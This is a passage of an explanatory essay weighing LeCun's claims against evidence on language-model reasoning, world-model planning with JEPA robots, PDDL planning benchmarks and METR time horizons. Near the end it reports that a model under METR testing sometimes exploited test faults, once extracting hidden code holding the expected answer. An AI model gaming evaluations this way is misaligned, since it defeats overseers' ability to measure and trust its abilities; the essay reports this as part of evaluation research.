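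Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, dispute the assumption of a constant error rate. They argue that most tokens are nearly certain given the text around them, and that errors are a risk mainly at a few key tokens, such as a factual claim or a logical connective. They cite a measurement that about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend on distant context. But even if only 9% of tokens carried any risk, at 1% each, the chance of a correct answer would be 40% at 1,000 tokens and 0.01% at 10,000. Their argument therefore needs the number of key tokens to grow more slowly than the text, which they offer as a hypothesis and haven't fitted to data.

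### How written steps add computation

If a model does a fixed amount of computation per token, as LeCun points out, it can get around this limit and do more computation by writing more tokens.

In the removal van example, a model that must reply with only the time to start loading has to get from the amount of furniture, the size of the van and the four o'clock deadline to "ten" in a single pass through its layers. If it can write out its working first, it can put down "two trips", then "six hours", then "ten". Each written result becomes part of the input for the next token, so the model only has to do one small step at a time. Writing a thousand tokens of working also uses about a thousand times as much computation as a one-token answer.

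*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues at Google, showed how much reasoning in steps could help. The researchers put eight worked examples, with the intermediate steps written out, before each question. This raised the score of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, from 18% to 57% on a set of school arithmetic problems, without changing the weights. Later that year another group found that just adding "Let's think step by step" to a question also produced large gains.

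Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) made a more controlled comparison in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99, and asked for the sum of the numbers belonging to a series of words. The task requires only looking up numbers and adding them. Without written steps, even DeepSeek-V3, a very large Chinese model, failed at sums of more than six words. DeepSeek-R1, the version trained to reason in writing, managed more than 100.

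### Training on answers that a program can check

Training on worked examples only teaches a model to imitate the way people present solutions, and people usually leave out their false starts. Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, lets the model learn from its own attempts which kinds of steps lead to correct answers.

Engineers start with problems whose answers are known. The model writes several attempts at each one, and a program compares the final answers with the key. Correct attempts get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0. In the method DeepSeek used, each attempt then receives a score that compares it with the others:

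A = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of eight attempts are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct attempts score +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Training makes the tokens in correct attempts more likely and those in wrong ones less likely, in proportion to the scores. If all eight attempts are correct or all are wrong, the scores are zero and the model learns nothing, so the problems have to be near the limit of what it can do.

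The program rewards each attempt based only on its final answer. Useful habits, such as checking a result by a different method, become more common because attempts that include them succeed more often. But faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer gets the same reward as sound reasoning.

OpenAI released the first widely used model of this kind, o1, in September 2024. The company reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on a 2024 qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for its standard model, GPT-4o. In January 2025 DeepSeek published its own method, which trained a model by reward alone. The model's score on the same exam rose from 15.6% to 71%, and during training it began writing longer solutions and going back over its steps. Anthropic and Google soon had reasoning models too.

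LeCun had told Fridman that systems able to plan an answer before giving it would appear over the next few years, but that their design would be "extremely different" from a language model. He wanted a network that gives every possible answer an energy, lower for better answers, much as Hopfield's network does for its states. The system would search abstract representations for the one with the lowest energy and only then turn it into words. Six months later, o1 was spending more computation on harder problems while still writing one token at a time. LeCun was right that this ability was missing, but adding it didn't require the new design he expected.

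Reasoning models aren't very good at judging how much effort a problem needs. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews studies in which models wrote far too much about simple problems and too little about hard ones. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) measured six open models, which wrote 8,281 tokens of reasoning on average. It estimates that 64% of the reasoning came after accuracy had peaked.

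It is also unclear how much of the ability is new. When researchers gave ordinary models many attempts at each problem and counted a success if any attempt was right, those models did about as well as reasoning models on an older set of competition problems. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) confirmed this result but found that reasoning models did better on newer competitions, by a growing margin. That may mean that training adds something on harder problems, or that both kinds of model had already seen the older ones. Either way, being right the first time is very useful, because a user who doesn't know the answer can't pick the one correct attempt out of 100.

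### Whether models catch their own errors

Sinha and colleagues also ran their adding task over many turns, with one new word per turn. Models without written reasoning became less reliable as the turns went on, whereas LeCun's assumptions imply equal reliability on every turn. To find out why reliability fell, the researchers put wrong totals into the record of the model's earlier answers. The more errors the record contained, the more often the model was wrong at turn 100, and larger models had the same weakness. LeCun's formula was therefore, if anything, too optimistic for ordinary language models.

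By contrast, versions of Qwen3, a Chinese model, with written reasoning switched on were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible explanation is that reward training pushes a model towards the right answer, while an ordinary model tends to continue patterns in the earlier text. The software also removed the reasoning from previous turns, which may have reduced the influence of old mistakes.

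Sinha and colleagues measured the longest sum each model could do in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120 steps, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432, and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If the errors were independent, GPT-5 would make about one mistake in 10,000 steps and Gemini about one in 540. The formula LeCun used to argue that long answers must fail also implies that cutting the error rate by a factor of ten allows answers ten times as long.

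Models correct their own errors much less reliably than the nine-in-ten example assumes. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) measured how often models recovered after their reasoning had gone wrong. Reasoning models recovered between 11% and 46% of the time across six tests. On the tests that needed the most reasoning, they recovered 2.3 to 2.7 times as often as ordinary models. But even if a model with a 1% chance of error per token caught half its errors, its chance of a correct answer at 1,000 tokens would be below 1%.

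Outside checks can do much better. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) did this with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. The system asked for each move separately and had the model vote until one move was ahead by a set number of votes. Suppose one vote in 100 is wrong, and every wrong vote names the same move. The chance that the wrong move gets k votes ahead first is

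1 / (1 + 99ᵏ)

For k = 4 that is about one in 96 million, which gives a 99% chance of finishing the whole puzzle without an error. Voting requires the errors to be independent, the same assumption that made LeCun's argument strong. It can't help with a fact the model hasn't learned, because most of the votes may then be wrong in the same way.

A proof checker such as Lean is stricter still. It rejects any faulty step, so whoever is writing the proof can try again until the step passes. Without such corrections, an average of one error per 100,000 lines would give a million-line proof about a one in 22,000 chance of being flawless. A long answer is therefore not an obstacle in itself if something reliable checks it along the way.

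### Scores on mathematics and unfamiliar puzzles

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. Its hardest level, Tier 4, contains research-level problems whose answers a program can check. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, an article on the Chinese technology site QbitAI.

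Those two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch released a corrected set with 43 Tier 4 problems, after addressing errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. But the corrections can't account for most of the rise. Even if errors had made it impossible to get credit for 42% of the original Tier 4 problems, a perfect mathematician would still have scored 58%.

ARC-AGI-2 tests something closer to Chollet's idea of intelligence. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. People with no special training can solve them. The best AI score was 3.0% in May 2025. By July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, had verified a score of 92.5%.

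LeCun also told Fridman that engineers could train a model on perhaps 80% of the things people ask, but that the remaining questions were so varied that the model would end up as "a giant lookup table". The foundation keeps its verification puzzles private, so a table of past answers wouldn't contain them. But a company can still train a model on thousands of similar puzzles, which makes the 92.5% score weaker evidence about completely different kinds of problems.

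### Apple's puzzles and the replies

In June 2025, when reasoning models still scored in single figures on both of these tests, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They worried that models might have seen ordinary test questions during training, so they used four puzzles that they could make gradually harder. These were the Tower of Hanoi, swapping two rows of checkers, rearranging stacks of blocks, and getting pairs of actors and agents across a river in a small boat without leaving any actor with a rival's agent. A simulator checked every move.

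"The Illusion of Thinking", a 2025 paper from Apple, compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without written reasoning, running each puzzle size 25 times with a limit of 64,000 tokens. The models without written reasoning did as well or better on easy puzzles, but the reasoning models did better on moderately hard ones. Past a certain size, the accuracy of both dropped to almost zero. Just before that point, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method in advance made no real difference.

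In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he credits mostly to the language model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) found a serious mistake in Apple's test. The river puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, but Apple counted these unsolvable cases as failures by the models. Lawsen also argued that models cut their answers short to avoid writing out a very long list of moves. When he asked for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials.

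Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible river puzzles from a revised version, but replied that some models had already failed with three pairs, where the solution takes only 11 moves. They also rejected the explanation that models failed because they ran out of space. The Tower of Hanoi with eight disks takes 255 moves, and models typically made their first illegal move at around move 40, long before space could have run out. They said that writing out the short program proves little about reasoning, because standard solutions were probably in the training data. That is a fair answer, but if the solutions were already familiar, the Tower of Hanoi was a poor choice for a test that was supposed to avoid familiar material.

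Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both experiments with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, which removed the problem of long answers, but the model still began to fail at about eight disks. On river puzzles that had a solution, the number of moves was a poor guide to difficulty. The model succeeded with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes about 200 moves, but had far more trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work.

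Sinha and colleagues think Apple's models knew what to do but slipped in carrying it out. LeCun's formula shows how such slips could look like a collapse. A first error at around move 40 suggests an error rate of about one in 40. At that rate, the chance of getting through 255 moves is 0.2%, even though the model is no more likely to err at move 200 than at move 20. But a steady error rate can't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve, or why the models' effort dropped.

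The experiments showed that the reasoning models of early 2025 couldn't reliably follow a simple procedure for a few hundred steps. Shojaee and colleagues went further and suggested "fundamental barriers" to general reasoning. Three months later, GPT-5 added numbers correctly for 2,176 steps, which is hard to reconcile with that suggestion, even though adding numbers is easier than most of Apple's puzzles.

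### Answers that no program can check

Reinforcement learning suits mathematics, programming and grid puzzles because a program can check the answers, which it can't do for a business strategy or advice on when a family should move. People or another model can grade such answers, but the training then rewards whatever persuades the grader, even if it is wrong.

Habits learned on mathematics might carry over to other subjects, since checking a step is useful in any of them. LeCun's own remark in February 2026 that models were strong in law is some support for this, because legal arguments have no answer key. But *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* reports that ordinary models scored 58.4% and reasoning models 54.1% on LogiQA2, a test of logic questions written in everyday language. The reasoning models were also less than half as likely to recover from an error. These were open models, so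 stronger ones might do better, but the result shows that training in step-by-step reasoning doesn't automatically help with every kind of question.

In a debate reported by The Decoder, Adam Brown of Google DeepMind compared next-token prediction to evolution, in which a simple rule applied on a huge scale has produced very complex results. He pointed to models that solve olympiad problems they had never seen, and he saw no sign of progress levelling off. LeCun replied that predicting text works because a dictionary is finite, so a model can give every possible next token a probability, whereas nobody can list every way a real physical scene might continue.

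The scores since then support Brown on problems that someone has already put into words or symbols. A reasoning model can calculate whether a two-metre sofa will go round a bend in the stairs, but someone has to give it the measurements and tell it that the sofa's legs unscrew and the banister is loose.

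## How a system plans with a model of the world

Someone who knows that the sofa's legs unscrew still has to decide when to unscrew them. They can picture moving the sofa up the stairs with its legs on, then with them off, and judge which way would get it into the new living room. This kind of planning requires predicting what an action will do and measuring how close the result is to the goal. LeCun said in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview that language models "certainly can't plan", a harsher verdict than he gave on their reasoning. He thought planning needed a world model.

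### Planning as optimisation

In symbols, a world model f predicts the next state, sₜ₊₁, from the present state, sₜ, and an action, aₜ:

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ)

To evaluate a sequence of n actions, software runs the model n times, using each predicted state as the input for the next prediction. It then looks for the actions a₁, …, aₙ that give the lowest total cost:

cost = c(s₂, g) + c(s₃, g) + … + c(sₙ₊₁, g)

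Here c measures how far a predicted state is from the goal g. Some planners apply c only to the last predicted state. The model doesn't change during planning, so engineers can give the system a new goal without retraining it. In the interview with LeCun and Manyika, LeCun says that language models, by contrast, need training for every situation they may be used in.

Suppose a robot has to push a packing box 20 cm to the right, and its world model predicts that every push moves the box exactly 10 cm. At each step the robot can push right, push left or wait, so there are nine possible sequences when it plans two steps ahead. The model predicts that two pushes to the right will put the box exactly at its target, so the software picks that sequence.

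The robot makes only the first push. The box is heavier than the model assumed, so the camera shows it at 7 cm. The software plans again from there. It predicts that two more pushes would move the box to 27 cm, which is 7 cm too far, and that one push and one wait would leave it at 17 cm, which is 3 cm short. The robot therefore pushes once more. If the box reaches 17 cm, no sequence of actions is better than waiting, and the robot stops there.

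Engineers call this loop model-predictive control. Because the robot looks again after every action, it can correct a wrong prediction before the error grows, as long as it can undo the mistake.

### Why long plans are hard

With ten possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ sequences. A computer that checked a billion of them per second would need about 3,000 years. Suppose someone supplies three intermediate goals that divide the task into four stages of five steps each. Each stage has 10⁵ sequences, so the whole search covers 4 × 10⁵, and the same computer finishes in less than a thousandth of a second.

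The calculation assumes that the subgoals are known and good. A bad subgoal may be impossible to reach, or easy to reach but useless. Having the kitchen packed, for example, is a sensible subgoal for the last day of a house move, but it would be a nuisance in week two. A system that has to find its own subgoals must search through possible intermediate situations, which nobody can list for it as they can the ten actions. It must also predict the result of a large step, such as packing a room, without working through every box. Planning in this way is called hierarchical planning, and researchers have solved it only in narrow cases.

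Practical planners test only some of the possible action sequences. In a common technique, the cross-entropy method, the planner starts with a batch of random sequences and predicts where each would lead. It keeps the best few, draws a new batch similar to those, and repeats this several times. The method works well if every step towards the goal also looks like progress. But if a gripper on the left side of a table has to bring a cup over from the right, it must first move right, which looks like moving away from the goal.

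The other problem is that prediction errors accumulate, because each prediction builds on the one before. *V-JEPA 2* (2025), which LeCun co-wrote, lists this as one of the limits on long plans. His argument against language models, that their errors accumulate, therefore also applies to his own alternative. The remedy is similar too, since the robot corrects errors by checking its predictions against what its camera shows.

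### LeCun's design

LeCun set out his alternative in a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. In his design, one module estimates the current state of the world from sensor data, and a world model predicts what would follow from possible actions. A cost module scores the predictions, and an actor module searches for the actions with the lowest cost. The design also includes a short-term memory and a module that sets up the others for each task.

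LeCun told Fridman that he and his colleagues had tried for about ten years, without much success, to train world models by having them predict the next frames of a video. Training a model to predict pixels penalises it for missing details it couldn't have known, such as what is in a painting that the camera hasn't yet turned towards.

His solution is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder E turns what the camera sees into a list of numbers, called features. A predictor P then predicts the features of the next view, y, from the features of the present one, x, and the action a:

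error = ‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖

Since the target is a set of features, the encoder can leave out details that nobody could predict. LeCun compares this to the gas law in physics, which relates pressure to temperature and volume without including the positions of individual molecules.

If the encoder produces the same numbers for every image, the predictor is always right even though the model has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse and have several ways of preventing it. *LeWorldModel* (2026), another paper LeCun co-wrote, trains the encoder to spread its features out in a bell-shaped distribution, which is impossible if they are all the same.

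For long plans, LeCun wants several such models stacked in levels. The lowest makes detailed short-term predictions, and each higher one predicts further ahead in less detail. He told Manyika that deciding which level to use for a given problem was "a different story".

### V-JEPA 2 on a robot arm

The researchers behind V-JEPA 2 trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video. They then trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, along with a record of how the arm moved. To give the robot a task, they showed it a picture of the result. The planner looked for actions that minimised

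‖P(z, s, a₁, …, aₙ) − G‖₁

where z stands for the features of the current camera image, s for the position of the arm and gripper, and G for the features of the goal picture. The cost is the sum of the absolute differences between predicted and desired features.

They tested the system on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training video, with ten trials of each task in each laboratory. The arm reached a given position every time. It grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%, and moved to a target while holding either object in 75%. In pick-and-place, which meant picking up an object and putting it down elsewhere, it succeeded in 80% of trials with the cup and 65% with the box. Pick-and-place includes a grasp, so its higher scores suggest that the tests weren't equally strict, or that so few trials give only a rough figure.

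People also did the hierarchical planning for pick-and-place. They gave the robot three pictures in turn, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination, and in place. The software switched from one picture to the next after a fixed number of steps. In a timed comparison, the planner looked only one action ahead, a movement of at most about 13 cm.

That comparison supports LeCun's case against predicting pixels. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds on a single graphics card to choose each action, so the 18 actions of a pick-and-place took nearly five minutes. Cosmos, a video-generating model from the chip company Nvidia, took four minutes per action and failed every pick-and-place trial. Each prediction also took Cosmos much longer, so the researchers let it consider only a tenth as many candidates per round. *V-JEPA 2* describes this as the first reported attempt to control a robot with Cosmos,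 and a version built for robot control might do better.

### Finding the subgoals automatically

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) tested the V-JEPA 2 planner without the extra pictures. When researchers at Meta and several universities gave the robot only the final image, its success rate at pick-and-place fell to zero. When they also supplied a picture of the grasp, it rose to 80% for both the cup and the box. The model could therefore predict the necessary movements well enough, but it lacked the subgoal.

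The researchers then added a second world model that predicts the result of a chunk of movement, which it represents with four numbers. A high-level planner searches for chunks that lead to the final picture. The first intermediate state it predicts becomes the goal for the ordinary planner, which works out the individual movements. Both planners replan after every action. From a single picture, this system succeeded in 70% of trials with the cup and 60% with the box, which is most of the success rate it reached with help from a person.

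Errors also accumulate less when the steps are large. Predicting two seconds ahead takes the ordinary model up to 16 steps, but the high-level model only one. The ordinary model was more accurate when predicting up to about one second ahead, and the high-level model was more accurate beyond about a second and a half. In a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block, adding the second level raised the success rate from 84% to 89% when the goal was 25 time steps away, and from 17% to 61% when it was 75 steps away.

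This is real hierarchical planning, but on a very small scale. The high-level model learned from clips of at most four seconds, and the researchers chose the intermediate points in those clips at random or at fixed intervals. The model cannot learn which situations make good stages in a plan. It also had to be kept crude, because describing each chunk with more numbers made the high-level planner propose subgoals that were harder for the ordinary planner to reach.

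Meta's researchers also tried making the world model bigger. In *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026), they trained models with up to 8 billion weights on 15,000 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. Given only a picture of the goal, the largest model grasped an object in 67% of trials, lifted it in 50%, and completed pick-and-place in 27%. It planned several steps in a few seconds, but used multiple graphics processors.

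| System | Pictures the robot received | Success at pick-and-place |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | Two subgoals and the final goal | Cup 80%, box 65% |
| V-JEPA 2, later test | Final goal only | Cup 0%, box 0% |
| V-JEPA 2, later test | One subgoal and the final goal | Cup 80%, box 80% |
| V-JEPA 2 with a second level | Final goal only | Cup 70%, box 60% |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion weights | Final goal only | 27% |

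RoboJEPA's test used a different set-up from the others, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, 27% without any subgoals suggests that a bigger model can solve part of the problem by itself. Zholus and colleagues noticed that models with fewer than 2 billion weights often opened the gripper by accident and dropped the object. They also fitted a formula for how the prediction error L falls as training computation C increases:

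L(C) = E + A·C^(α − γ ln C)

E is the error that remains however much computation the researchers use, and the other letters are constants they estimated from the data. The error of their largest models was already close to E. They concluded that further progress would probably need more varied recordings of robots, which are expensive to collect.

Two other papers address the subgoals themselves. In *H-JEPA* (2026), each level learns its own features, and higher levels discard whatever changes too fast to predict, much as LeCun proposed. It planned better than a single level and used less computation, but the researchers have yet to test it on a physical robot. *FF-JEPA* (2026) learns from demonstrations to propose its own subgoals, so it doesn't need a goal picture. Its results are preliminary and come from the task with the T-shaped block. Better features also help. *Slot-JEPA* (2026),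 which organises its predictions around objects, succeeded in 86.1% of trials on a set of robot-arm tasks, compared with 35.2% for V-JEPA 2.1, an updated version of Meta's model.

World models also compete with systems that don't search for a plan. A vision-language-action model learns from recordings of people operating robots, then produces movements directly from camera images and a written instruction. In the hierarchical-planning study, one such model, π0.5, completed pick-and-place in 68% of trials with the cup and 36% with the box. In the RoboJEPA tests, it scored 53% on pick-and-place, about twice RoboJEPA's rate, but never succeeded at just lifting an object. Zholus and colleagues suspect its training recordings contained few instructions to "lift" anything. That explanation fits LeCun's argument that systems without planning need training for each situation, though π0.5 also had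 the advantage of extra training on the same type of robot.

### What AMI Labs has shown

These robot results come mostly from Meta and universities. LeCun says his company, AMI Labs, grew out of a project inside Meta, so the results are reasonable evidence about the approach he took with him, but they don't show what the company has added. According to the Observer, investors including Nvidia and Jeff Bezos valued AMI at $3.5 billion in March 2026. It plans products for industrial control, robotics, wearable devices and health care, and its first partner is Nabla, a health AI company that AMI's chief executive co-founded. By June, AMI had attracted investors and experienced researchers, but the Observer's account that month gives no test results and describes no working product.

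### Language models that write plans

A language model can also write out a plan directly. Researchers usually test this with problems in PDDL, a formal language for specifying the objects, the starting situation, the goal and the rules for each action. In Blocksworld, the best-known example, a hand rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. The hand can pick up a block only if it is empty and nothing is on top of the block. A program can check a plan by carrying out the steps in order and testing whether the rules allow each one.

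Classical planners, which researchers have developed over decades, use these rules to search for a solution. To avoid trying every sequence of actions, they estimate how far each situation is from the goal. One old estimate is calculated as if actions never undid anything, so that a block in the hand is also still on the table. This makes the problem much easier but keeps most of its structure. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.93 between how this estimate ranked problems and how the length of their shortest solution ranked them.

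PlanBench, which Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests language models on problems of this kind. One part of it, Mystery Blocksworld, keeps the rules of Blocksworld but replaces the names of the actions and relations, so that "stack A on B" might become "glorp A B". A classical planner solves the renamed version in the same way. Early language models did badly on the ordinary problems and failed almost completely on the renamed ones, which suggested that they relied on familiar words about blocks instead of working out what each action would do. LeCun's statement that language models "certainly can't plan" fairly described the evidence in March 2024.

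The results have changed a great deal since then. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models, averaged about 97% on four sets of PlanBench problems, including Mystery Blocksworld, while GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6%. But PlanBench is quite easy by the standards of classical planning. Its Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and can be solved in 16 steps or fewer.

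In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) used much harder problems, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks. They created 45 new problems in each of eight domains, which made it less likely that a model had seen the answers in training. The models had no tools and had to write the complete plan themselves. The classical planners had 30 minutes per problem. The researchers also made a second version of every problem, with random strings in place of all the names.

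| System | Solved with normal names (of 360) | Solved with random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, classical planner | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA, classical planner | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Scorpion Maidu, one of the best classical planners available and the winner of its category at the 2023 International Planning Competition. Training in step-by-step reasoning probably explains most of the gap between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. But classical planners are still clearly better at finding the shortest plan, not just one that works. They also need far less computing power, since they run on a single processor core and often finish in seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory.

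Language models still solve fewer planning problems when the names in them are random. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 6% of its solutions, but DeepSeek-R1 lost 41%. Debnath and colleagues found a similar drop in the language model they tested on small Blocksworld problems, from 67.5% valid plans to 40%. The model never refused to answer, but it produced more actions that broke the rules or weren't properly written.

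Recognising puzzles from memory doesn't seem to explain Gemini's success. Its written reasoning showed that it often recognised a familiar puzzle behind the random names, but only in four of the eight domains. In Corrêa and colleagues' figures, its total fell from 104 to 97 solutions in those four domains and from 141 to 134 in the others, a loss of seven in each group.

### Whether language models predict consequences

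LeCun told Manyika that a pure language model lacks the ability to predict and plan that he was describing. "There's no search in a pure LLM," he said. The planning results are hard to reconcile with his claim about prediction. Some of the valid plans had more than 200 steps, and each action was legal only because of what the earlier ones had done. A model that couldn't keep track of consequences in some form would have made an illegal move long before the end.

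The language models' successes may not have required much foresight, however. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from the bottom up, which always works and requires comparing almost no alternatives. Language models did best in domains with repetitive solutions, such as Spanner, where GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 problems. In Sokoban, where pushing a box into a corner can make the puzzle impossible, Gemini solved 15 problems and Scorpion Maidu solved 22. The results are therefore stronger evidence that language models can follow the effects of actions than that they can search well among many possible plans.

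LeCun could also reply that a reasoning model is no longer a pure language model. He told Manyika that some systems search by generating many possible answers and having a separate network choose the best. A reasoning model does something similar when it goes back over its steps. If that means it isn't a pure language model, his claim may still be true, but it no longer applies to the systems he is competing with.

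His stronger point is that the planning problems come with a world model. The PDDL rules specify exactly what every action does, and the language model only has to apply them. V-JEPA 2 and its successors had to learn the effects of actions from video, such as what happens when a gripper closes slightly to the left of a cup. The language model results are weak evidence about that kind of prediction, and the robot results are equally weak evidence about plans with hundreds of steps.

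Much of a house move falls outside both sets of tests. The rules are incomplete, and nobody has listed mistakes such as cancelling the internet too early. A language model's training text may well include that mistake, but the data for a world model trained on robot arms does not. The world model has the advantage when it comes to moving a sofa on the stairs. *V-JEPA 2* and *H-JEPA* both suggest connecting world models to language, which would at least let someone tell the robot where to put the sofa instead of showing it a photograph of the sofa already there.

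## How the parts work together on long tasks

LeCun's list requires memory, reasoning and planning to work together as well as separately. Tests of a single ability can't measure how hard it is to combine them. A programmer fixing a bug in a large program, for example, may make a change, find that it caused a different bug, work out why, and decide what to try next. This takes reasoning and planning, and also memory of what has already failed. Researchers now test whole AI systems on this kind of work.

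### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR is an independent research organisation that tests what AI systems can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), its first paper on the subject, proposed measuring a system by its 50% time horizon, which is how long skilled people typically take to do tasks that the system completes half the time. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the system works on them. AI systems are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

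METR measures how long tasks take humans by paying people to do them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes these people as professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. If several people succeed at a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, so times of two and eight hours would give a task length of four hours. For tasks without reliable times, it uses an estimate. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each.

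The model then attempts each task several times inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, manages its context and runs it in a loop. METR scores each attempt as a pass or a fail and fits a curve to the results. The formula that METR (2026) published in March can be rearranged to give the chance of success on a task of length t as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The fitting software chooses h and β separately for each model. When t equals h, the fraction is ½, so h is the 50% horizon. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon:

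t = h × (¼)^(1/β)

The number β sets how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes its figures from METR's data file, lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. These figures imply a β of about 0.6. If β were 1, the 80% horizon would be three hours.

For someone who wants to hand over a job without checking it again, the 70-minute figure matters more than the 12-hour one, and even an 80% chance of success may be too low. METR can't yet provide a 99% horizon. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) estimated that this would take about 300 varied tasks in each band of task lengths, which is more than its entire set contains.

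### From minutes to hours

The horizons have grown enormously since GPT-4. In the table below, METR (2026) published the first five values in January.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
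| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 5.3 to 60.6 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours | Outside the reliable range |

In March METR corrected a mistake in its software that had made its curves of success rate against task length too flat. For strong models, the mistake inflated the 50% horizon, which is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 is now about 4.9 hours.

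METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR has timed people on just five of those. None is longer than 30 hours. The strongest models therefore fail few tasks, and the curve's position at the long end depends heavily on results on shorter tasks. METR showed this by altering the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine because the curve dropped more steeply. Leaving out the tasks METR has made public cut the horizon to just over seven hours.

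Cheating has made the time horizons of the newest models even harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model sometimes exploited faults in the test, in one case by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated its time horizon at 11.3 hours if these attempts were counted as failures, 71 hours if they were discarded, and more than 270 hours if they were counted as successes. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

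The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. METR's January figures show the horizon doubling every 196 days since 2019 and every 89 days since 2024. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that METR uses contrived tasks and times a very small, biased sample of people. The objection to the sample matters less for the trend than for individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a consistent error in the human times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by more than 10%. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which remains untested.

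However, a tenfold increase in time horizon may not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them two minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. A good part of the rise in time horizons from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet was within this easier range, but the rise since then was not.

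METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still improving exponentially.

### ARC-AGI-3 with two kinds of memory

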